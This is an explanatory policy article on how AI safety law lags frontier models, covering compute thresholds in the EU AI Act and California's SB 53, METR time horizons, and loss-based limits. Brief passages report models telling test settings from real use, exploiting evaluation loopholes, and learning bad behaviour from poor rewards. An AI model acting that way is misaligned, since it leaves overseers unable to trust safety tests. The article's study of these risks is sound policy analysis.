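# Regulatory lag and frontier AI: can safety rules stay current?

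## What regulatory lag is and how to measure it

Regulatory lag is the gap between what a rule requires and what current AI systems would call for, caused by the time it takes to make or change the rule. The term applies most strongly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, though each law has its own test for which models count. A few companies release new frontier models every few months, while legislatures and agencies usually take years to write a rule and often years more to revise it.

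Binding safety rules for these models are recent. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, found that 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a written policy on how a developer tests for severe risks and what safeguards it applies at each level of risk. According to the report, most risk management of this kind was still voluntary at the start of 2026, but a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of it into law. Once a practice is written into law, how long it stays current depends partly on how quickly the law is revised.

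### Three forms of lag

A rule can fall behind in its scope, its content or its enforcement.

Scope lag occurs when the legal test for coverage misses the models that matter. Several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, to determine which models they cover. A common threshold is 10^26 operations. If better methods produce the same capability with less compute, a dangerous model can fall below the threshold even though the law hasn't changed.

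Content lag means that a rule covers the right models but requires outdated tests or safeguards. US air pollution law has an example. In 1990 Congress set graduated penalties and duties for states with too much ozone in their air, and tied the grades to the ozone standard of the day, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review that standard every five years, but Congress wrote the duties as if the standard would never change. In 1997 the EPA changed both the level and the form of the standard. The graduated duties no longer fit the new standard, and years of litigation and rewriting followed.

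Enforcement lag means that duties exist before anyone can check whether they are met. A law can oblige a developer to test for dangerous capabilities while the regulator lacks the staff and methods to tell a good test from a poor one. Testing is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Courts add further delay. In 2001, a US appeals court ruled on alleged anticompetitive conduct by Microsoft that was six years old, and the judges remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry."

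Lag can also leave a rule too strict. The Delaney Clause, a 1958 amendment to US food law, banned any food additive that caused cancer in animal tests. Carcinogens looked rare at the time. Later work suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, and regulators tried to exempt additives with trivial risks. Courts repeatedly ruled that only Congress could do that. Congress acted in 1996, 38 years after passing the clause.

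### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Scholars of law and technology call the mismatch between the two speeds the pacing problem. They attribute it both to lawmakers writing statutes for a fixed picture of the world, as with the ozone standard, and to legal institutions becoming slower. A legislature can take up only a few subjects in a session, often after a crisis, and may not return to any of them for decades. US agencies have to produce more and more analysis before a rule will survive in court, a trend lawyers call ossification. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, adds that agencies respond by avoiding formal rulemaking and turning to guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are harder for the public to see and contest.

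The evidence for the pacing problem is broad but rather loose. Much of it consists of single cases and statements by experts in fields from genetics to nanotechnology. Researchers still dispute the extent and causes of ossification, but few doubt that the legal burden on agencies has grown.

A faster legislature would still face a second difficulty, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that the harms exist or will exist and can still change the technology. These conditions seldom hold together. Early on, people can control the technology but don't know enough to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his book on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." The law review article *Social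 Control of Technological Risks* explains that early knowledge is scarce because young technologies are still changing and their effects become evident only as people deploy them, scale them up and build them into social and economic life.

Bengio and colleagues describe a version of the Collingridge dilemma for general-purpose AI, which they call the evidence dilemma. Capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective measures, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge had in mind a single transition from an early phase to a late one. With frontier models, the early phase recurs because evidence about one generation often arrives when the next is already in use.

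*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions three assumptions behind the dilemma, about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act. Collingridge himself suggested ways around it. Genus and Stirling list them, including keeping several technical options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and managing entrenchment, the process by which a technology becomes too embedded to change. These approaches share the idea of corrigibility, which is that when nobody can foresee the consequences of a decision, it is better to choose one that people can easily correct later. The same advice applies to regulation, because lawmakers who cannot know what rules next year's models will need can still decide how hard their rules will be to change.

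### Precise rules and broad standards

One way to make change less necessary is to write the duty broadly. Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes its content in advance, like a speed limit. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves the content to whoever applies it later. (Technical standards, the detailed documents that engineering bodies publish, are a different thing and often consist of very precise rules.)

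For frontier AI, a precise rule might require a developer to run a named test and add a named safeguard if the model scores above a set threshold. Everyone knows what compliance means, and an inspector can check it quickly, but the rule starts to go out of date the day someone drafts it. A broad standard might instead require the developer to take reasonable care against catastrophic misuse. That wording could stand for twenty years, because what counts as reasonable can rise as models and safeguards improve. But somebody has to decide what it means at any given moment. If a court decides, the answer may come years after the conduct, as in the Microsoft case. If the company decides, it is interpreting its own duty. Broad drafting therefore moves much of the lag from the rule's content to its enforcement.

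Dickinson goes furthest in arguing for general rules. He argues that tort, contract, fraud and criminal law already cover most of the harm that new technologies do, and that legal change in response to them should be "rare, modest, and general." He says rules for a specific technology force regulators to guess how it will develop, may lock in early designs, and tend to favour the large companies that help shape them. The Delaney Clause supports his view that specific wording has drawbacks. His remedy suits harms that are frequent and small enough for courts to learn from case by case. It suits rare, very large harms less well, because tort law mostly acts after the injury, and the first case may be the one a safety rule was meant to prevent.

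### How fast models change and how fast rules do

Release dates are the simplest measure of the pace of frontier AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates OpenAI's GPT-5 to 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 to 13 November and GPT-5.2 to 11 December. It dates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to 22 May 2025, Opus 4.1 to 5 August and Opus 4.5 to 24 November. The pace held in 2026. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 came only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The nonprofit evaluator METR added results for GPT-5.3-Codex in February and GPT-5.4 in April to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also lists GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 among recent models not yet measured. The gaps between dated releases from the same company range from about one month to just under four.

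A new model version may be a large advance or a small one, so release dates should be read alongside a measure of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. According to Epoch AI, the best score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years of its data as over the two years before, with the pace changing in April 2024. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 125.8, Claude 3 Opus, from the end of February 2024, scored 126.6, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 154.0. The individual scores are uncertain, and GPT-4's interval spans 18 points, but the 27-point rise in the 21 months between Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro is much larger than that.

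METR's measure has a unit that is easier to grasp. Its time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which a model should succeed with a given probability. METR takes a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs the model on all of them and fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

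P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for a task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The figure describes the difficulty of a task. It does not tell how long a model can run unattended, and it does not carry over to whole jobs, which are messier than the tasks in the set.

Cotra writes that this horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. On that trend she expected it to reach a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but in January she forecast 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative.

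Rulemaking often takes years. Most binding federal regulations in the United States go through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from the public, responds to the important ones and then issues a final text. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at sixteen rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on a text. The AI Act took three years and three months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both released during that time.

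### Tests wear out too

A rule that ties duties to measured capability can adjust as models improve, but only while the measurement remains reliable. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the organisation's task set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On 8 May, a little over three months later, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

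To locate a model's limit, a tester needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence for setting an upper bound. The central estimate of its time horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Statistical choices also began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to speeding up AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

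Suppose a law in January 2026 had required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 24 hours. By May, nobody could have said with confidence whether a leading model had crossed that threshold, so the duty would have been impossible to check even though the law's wording was still up to date.

### A simple model of a rule's age

One calculation can combine the two speeds. Let D be the process delay, the number of months from recognising that a rule must change to the changed rule being in force. Let T be the revision interval, the number of months between revisions. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. A rule rests on what its drafters knew when they recognised the need for it. That knowledge is D months old when the rule comes into force and D + T months old when the next version replaces it. Because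 it ages at a steady rate, its average age over the rule's life is D + T/2.

Dividing by d, the time that capability takes to double, turns age into doublings missed:

average doublings missed = (D + T/2) / d

worst case = (D + T) / d

The inputs in the table are illustrative and don't describe any actual law. The top row resembles a fairly quick statute revised every two years, and the second row resembles an internal policy revised every quarter. The lower two rows mix the values to show what happens when only one improves. The doubling time is four months.

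| Process delay D (months) | Revision interval T (months) | Average age (months) | Average doublings missed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 24 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 3 | 13.5 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

Half a doubling is a factor of about 1.4, six doublings a factor of 64, and nine a factor of 512. The mixed rows show that neither remedy is enough alone. Revising a rule quarterly when each change takes a year still leaves it more than three doublings behind on average, and would require preparing several revisions at once. Lawyers' proposals for the pacing problem either limit T or shorten D. Sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date, and compulsory periodic reviews limit T. Direct final rulemaking, in which a US agency issues a rule without a comment period and withdraws it if substantial objections arrive, shortens D.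 For ordinary notice and comment, D is the larger problem. With the four-year average from 2009 and a four-month doubling time, a rule would be twelve doublings old on the day it took effect.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, d. Four months is faster than the trend from 2019 to 2025. With a doubling time of seven months, which is closer to that trend, the statute in the top row misses 3.4 doublings on average and 5.1 at worst, while the internal policy misses 0.3 on average and 0.5 at worst. The gap between them is smaller than at four months, but the ratio of their averages is still twelve to one because the doubling time cancels out.

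In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and one plausible kind of systematic error shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These results are fairly reassuring for the formula, which uses only the rate of growth, but they are a problem for any law that would specify a horizon in hours. The doubling time could also change if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

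Some doublings also represent more progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but climbs steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Counting doublings between 2 and 30 minutes overstates how much changed.

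A larger weakness is that the model assumes all parts of a rule age at the same rate. A duty to achieve an outcome, such as keeping an AI model's weights from being stolen, ages slowly, while a duty to run a named test can be obsolete within months, as METR's own tasks show. Most laws contain both kinds of duty, and the number of doublings missed is a far better measure of how outdated the second kind is.

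The model also counts lag only from the point of recognition, which itself takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks of calendar time to evaluate a single AI model, and it does not evaluate them all. Two weeks adds little to the year a statute takes, but it equals the entire process delay in the quarterly policy. As a rule-maker gets faster, measurement therefore accounts for a larger share of its remaining lag.

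### Which clock matters

All of this treats growth in AI capabilities as the pace that rules must match. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI is transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they hold that the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. In their example from medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed the basis for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. There they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both transformed society.

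If they are right, the formula uses the wrong d for many purposes. A rule on AI in hospitals has to keep up with what hospitals do, and hospitals change slowly enough that revising the rule every two years may be tolerable. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that capability is growing as evenly as the usual measurements suggest. They see a widening gap between open-ended tasks and tasks where success is easy to verify, on which AI has advanced rapidly. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced.

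The objection is strong where harm depends on wide adoption, but weaker where a single user can cause it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. Such users don't need approval from a hospital board or procurement office. Intrusions also either work or fail, so they are among the verifiable tasks on which Kapoor and colleagues agree that progress is fast. Rules against this kind of misuse have to keep pace with capabilities, while rules about work, medicine or schooling can mostly keep pace with adoption, which is slower. Frontier safety laws deal largely with severe risks, so the shorter doubling times apply to them, though Kapoor and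 colleagues would put more of the effort into making society resilient and less into controlling models.

Under either clock, regulatory lag is defined by comparing a rule with what current systems "would call for". There is no agreed measure of that, so two people can agree on every date in a rule's history and still disagree about whether it lags. Dickinson argues that existing general law is often adequate. Bengio and colleagues, who make no policy recommendations, warn of harm from acting too early as well as too late. Some lawyers deny that the law should try to keep up at all. Warren Burger, later Chief Justice of the United States, wrote in 1967 that it was not the law's role "to keep fully in pace with science". Law that changes slowly also gives people something stable to plan around.

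A rule's age is easier to establish than its adequacy, but it is only a proxy for adequacy. A policy that its owner weakened every quarter would score very well on the formula. California's mandate for zero-emission cars, adopted in 1990, required a review every two years, and these reviews led to a long series of delays and revisions. They kept the programme in line with what manufacturers could build, but also led to instability and strategic behaviour. Judging a rule's record therefore requires knowing the direction of its revisions as well as their dates. Five facts can be found without settling what adequate regulation would be: how long the rule took to make, how often its makers can revise it, who may revise it, whether past revisions tightened or loosened it, and who outside the organisation checks compliance.

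## Training-compute thresholds written into law

Today's frontier AI laws use two training-compute thresholds. The EU AI Act's strictest tier starts at 10^25 operations, while California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act start at 10^26. Both figures date from the last months of 2023, so there are now three years of evidence on how well a fixed threshold stays current.

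### Where the two numbers came from

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, introduced a reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations. Companies had to report to the federal government on any model above it, or above 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 when the order was signed. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date, and the 10^26 threshold applied only until the Secretary had defined them.

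EU negotiators, who were working on the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models at about the same time, set their threshold ten times lower. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at around 2×10^25, which is above the EU threshold but below the American one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the order's figure as a benchmark for the EU negotiators and still the reference point for most US state bills.

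California's first attempt, SB 1047, combined a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the compute threshold but dropped the cost test. Its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislators passed a version of RAISE with the $100 million cost test, then adopted California's criteria in the final text. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

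### Why legislators chose compute

A developer can work out its training compute before it starts. For a standard language model the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6×10^25 operations, which puts it over the European line and under the American one. Its developer knows this when it books the chips, months before anyone can test what the model can do.

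Compute also tracked capability well when the drafters chose it. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, larger training runs had produced better models fairly predictably, and only a few rich companies could afford the largest. A high threshold spared startups and universities without naming any company. SB 53 tells officials who advise on its definitions to look for criteria that let a developer determine early and simply whether the law covers it, and that let outsiders verify the answer. Compute works very well for early and simple determination, but later events showed that it is hard for outsiders to verify.

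### How the proxy decays

Legislators care about dangerous capability, and the operation count only stands in for it. Four developments have loosened the connection.

The largest is algorithmic efficiency, the gain from better architectures, data and training methods. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it at about sixfold a year. If a capability needs C₀ operations today, then t years later it needs

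C(t) = C₀ / 6^t.

| Years after drafting | Operations needed for what first took 10^26 | What 10^26 operations can now build, in first-year operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7×10^25 | 6×10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8×10^24 | 3.6×10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6×10^23 | 2.2×10^28 |

If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations to train, California's threshold, will take less than the European threshold of 10^25 in about 15 months. Ho and colleagues' sixfold figure is an average, and some improvements help only very large runs, but even at a threefold yearly gain the same drop takes only 25 months. Meanwhile, a developer that keeps its training runs just under 10^26 operations can build much stronger models each year without getting any closer to California's threshold.

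Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, adds capability after the first stage of training on text. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of data that Anthropic released in December, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were equally good at predicting text after the first stage, yet their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. The operations used for reinforcement learning do count towards a legal threshold, but each adds more capability than the drafters' rule of thumb implied.

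In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model may keep much of the large one's ability on the tasks it has learned, even if it took 5×10^24 operations to train and the large one took 2×10^26, forty times as many. New York's legislators tried to cover such models in an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which had a separate tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS links that tier to the alarm over the Chinese company DeepSeek and its R1 model. The final text has no such tier. CSIS points out that a rule specific to distillation would have missed any other technique that produces small but powerful models.

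Finally, the training count excludes the computation used to run a model after training. A user can let a model reason for longer, or run it many times and keep the best result. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent try, it has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain is smaller. The gain matters most where success is easy to recognise, as when an attacker tests whether an exploit works.

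### Anthropic's disclosure

By late 2026, training compute had become a weaker guide to which models were at the frontier. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many had taken considerably fewer (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic clarified that these training totals include reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, 2026).

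Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he thinks has driven most of the growth in capability. He adds that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in a single training run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. Compute remains very important to that research, but much of it now goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

The disclosure only partly matches earlier outside estimates. CSIS cites Epoch AI's database as of May 2026, which listed three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. No Claude model was among the three, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement. But the database holds estimates, and a model can be missing because nobody outside the company knows its compute. According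 to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. On LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at about 3×10^26 and lowered his guess after the announcement. If well-informed outsiders can be wrong by a factor of three or more, a regulator that relies on public information can't tell whether a model is above the threshold.

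The list also shows that the threshold now ranks models poorly. It includes GPT-4.5, which scored 137 on Anthropic's index, but not OpenAI's o3, which scored 149.

### Who is still covered

SB 53 may still apply to Anthropic. The statute defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. The definition has no exit clause, so a single such model seems enough to keep a company covered. Nesov reads "most" as allowing for the possibility that Anthropic's largest model lines, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, Anthropic is a frontier developer and, given its revenue, a large one.

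Most of the duties, however, apply only to a developer's frontier models. SB 53 limits the required safety framework, the reports due at deployment, the reports of serious incidents and the definition of catastrophic risk to these models. A Claude model trained with 6×10^25 operations falls outside nearly all of this, no matter how capable it is, unless Anthropic chooses to include it. A company that never crossed the compute threshold would have no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue, and Kaplan's remark about staying at the frontier makes such a company plausible.

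SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run plus those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change the developer makes to the model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6×10^25 operations, builds a successor from it with another 3×10^25, and then builds a second successor from the first with 3×10^25 more. The second successor's total is 1.2×10^26, so it is covered even though no single run reached the 10^26 threshold. The text is less clear on distillation, because the student is a new model and the definition doesn't plainly add the operations used to train its teacher.

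The EU AI Act counts training compute more broadly. Its recitals include synthetic data generation, so compute that a large model uses to generate training data for a smaller one counts towards the smaller model's total. The EU threshold is also 10^25 operations, so most of the Claude models that fall outside SB 53's model-level duties could still be in the EU's top tier. Anthropic's statement leaves this unclear, because "considerably less" than 10^26 could be above or below 10^25.

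### Ways to repair a threshold

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that will shape California's approach for years. How long a poor choice lasts depends on who can correct it.

| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act, Article 51 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to make | Signed by the president, with no legislative stage | Three years and three months | About one year |
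| How often revisable | Whenever Commerce chose | Whenever the Commission finds it necessary | Advice every year, change only by new statute |
| Who may revise | Secretary of Commerce | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Legislature and governor |
| Direction so far | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 | Still 10^25 in June 2026 | Unchanged, with a bill pending to tighten it |
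| Outside check | Commerce, from company reports | The Commission's AI Office and a scientific panel | State attorney general, relying largely on companies' own counts |

In principle, the executive order's threshold was the quickest to update, since one official could change it. The order was also the easiest to revoke and lasted less than fifteen months.

Article 51 lets the European Commission amend the threshold by delegated act, a measure that changes limited parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. The Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object and can extend that by three more. If the process took six months, a sixfold yearly gain would erode the new threshold by a factor of about 2.4 before it applied.

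The Commission can also designate an individual model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It considers criteria such as benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. The Commission can do this because compute only creates a presumption of systemic risk in the EU. The underlying test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Designation is the better response to distillation and other surprises because it doesn't require a new threshold. But the Commission has to learn about the model first, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify it.

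In California, by contrast, only the legislature can change the legal definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. Starting no later than January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them. CSIS quotes a clause from an earlier draft of SB 53 that told the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk. Any change would still have required a new statute, and the legislature dropped the clause. On smaller developers, the enacted law contains only a finding, in which the California Legislature (2025) acknowledged that their models may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

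The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, would make 10^26 operations one of several tests of a company's scale and let a new commission adjust the figure by regulation. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission would have seven members and would also define a capability threshold. These powers would bring California close to the European model.

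The legislature may act first. On 18 November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. On 7 December, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would, among other changes, lower SB 53's threshold tenfold, to 10^25. In *RTFB*, a reading of the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that it carries out the administration's recommendations and in places goes further. The bill came less than three weeks after the recommendations, but it would take much longer to come into force. Unless it passes as an urgency measure, a law enacted in the 2027 session takes effect in January 2028, almost 13 months after the bill's introduction. A tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of decay at the sixfold annual rate, so most of the benefit would be gone by the time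 the law took effect.

### The objection about startups

Lowering the threshold risks covering companies that are not at the frontier. In October 2026 David Sacks, the investor President Trump had picked as his AI adviser in 2024, attacked a draft federal bill that also used 10^25 and that he described as written by Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

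His argument depends largely on the word "eventually", and it has some merit. SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with a cost of $100 million. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^25 costs about $10 million, which a well-funded startup can already pay. As hardware prices fall, more companies will cross any fixed compute threshold, even with ordinary models, while efficiency gains let capable models stay below it.

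A revenue test addresses much of the objection. The California State Assembly's privacy committee added a $100 million test to SB 53 in 2025 to avoid over-burdening smaller startups. Assembly analysts later listed a higher figure among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. With the final test at $500 million, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would bring few startups under the heavier duties. SB 53's lighter duties have no revenue test, so a startup above 10^25 would have to publish a short report on each new model and disclose serious incidents. The heavier duties would still not cover a small company with a dangerous model, a case the legislature foresaw in its finding and left for later.

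### Loss and capability indices as replacements

Two measures could take over from compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the first in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning begins. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N, it is

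L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Perplexity is e^L, so the two carry the same information. Loss doesn't hit a ceiling the way test scores do, and it may give early warning of abilities nobody is testing for. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits and to hold off crossing each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. That is a stricter use than deciding which models a law covers, but the same number could do either job.

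Unlike compute, loss reflects gains in pretraining efficiency. For that reason, a METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called it "directionally much better than just compute". But loss doesn't reflect gains from later training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly better (lower) loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, though o3 was more capable. A law based on loss would therefore have covered the weaker model first, a problem that compute thresholds also have.

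Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because they split text differently. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers loss per token without improving prediction. If a passage has a total loss of 300 and one company splits it into 250 tokens, the loss is 1.2 per token. A company that splits it into 375 tokens gets 0.8 from an equally good model. Dividing by characters instead of tokens fixes this if everyone uses the same passage, but OpenAI measured its models on its own codebase, which outsiders can't see.

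A fixed loss figure could also go out of date very quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted OpenAI's figures with two straight lines and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November. On the recent slope, the company would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. On the older slope, reaching 0.70 would have taken about a year and a half, so a legislature that wrote that figure into a bill in 2025 could have expected years of notice rather than months.

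Developers can also easily make a model's loss look worse. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that at once, but Kaplan mentions subtler methods, such as changing the learning rate late in training or using a different training objective. Customers don't choose a model for its loss, so a developer sacrifices almost nothing by making it worse. Unless everyone relies on the companies' good faith, competent auditors would have to look for such tricks, for instance by reading the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues still support loss limits, with a reasonable third party as adjudicator, and think that party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

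Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards small models trained with very heavy reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach bad behaviour. Among four recent Claude models, scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence, because the largest model was also the most aware of being tested, and the scores come from a company with a stake in larger pretraining runs. A legal trigger based on loss would create a milder version of the same incentive.

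The second replacement is a capability index such as Epoch AI's, which Kaplan wants to use alongside loss. It measures the finished model, so it reflects reinforcement learning and distillation as well as efficiency. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's argument, the index is also harder to game, because a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, and auditors have a better chance of catching misreporting. But the score depends on how hard the tester tries to get the best performance from a model. Anthropic ran Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so the two sets of scores on its index aren't strictly comparable.

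An index built from benchmarks goes out of date as its benchmarks do. Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so scores can't legitimately rise much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting them. Such tests have to be replaced to keep an index current, and each replacement can shift the scale. If a law relied on the index, whoever picked the new tests would in effect be amending the law. Anthropic's version is poorly suited to this use because it relies mostly on private benchmarks and, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

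An index is also available later than the other measures. A developer knows a model's compute before training and its loss partway through, but learns its capability score only once the model exists, when the developer's own staff may already be using it. Kaplan proposes combining the measures, with loss as an early warning, capability tests after training, and embedded outside evaluators who can examine unreleased models. In Europe, Article 51 already allows something similar, because the Commission may use delegated acts to add benchmarks and indicators as well as to move the compute threshold. Making either change to SB 53 would require a new statute.

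## Safety frameworks that AI companies write and revise themselves

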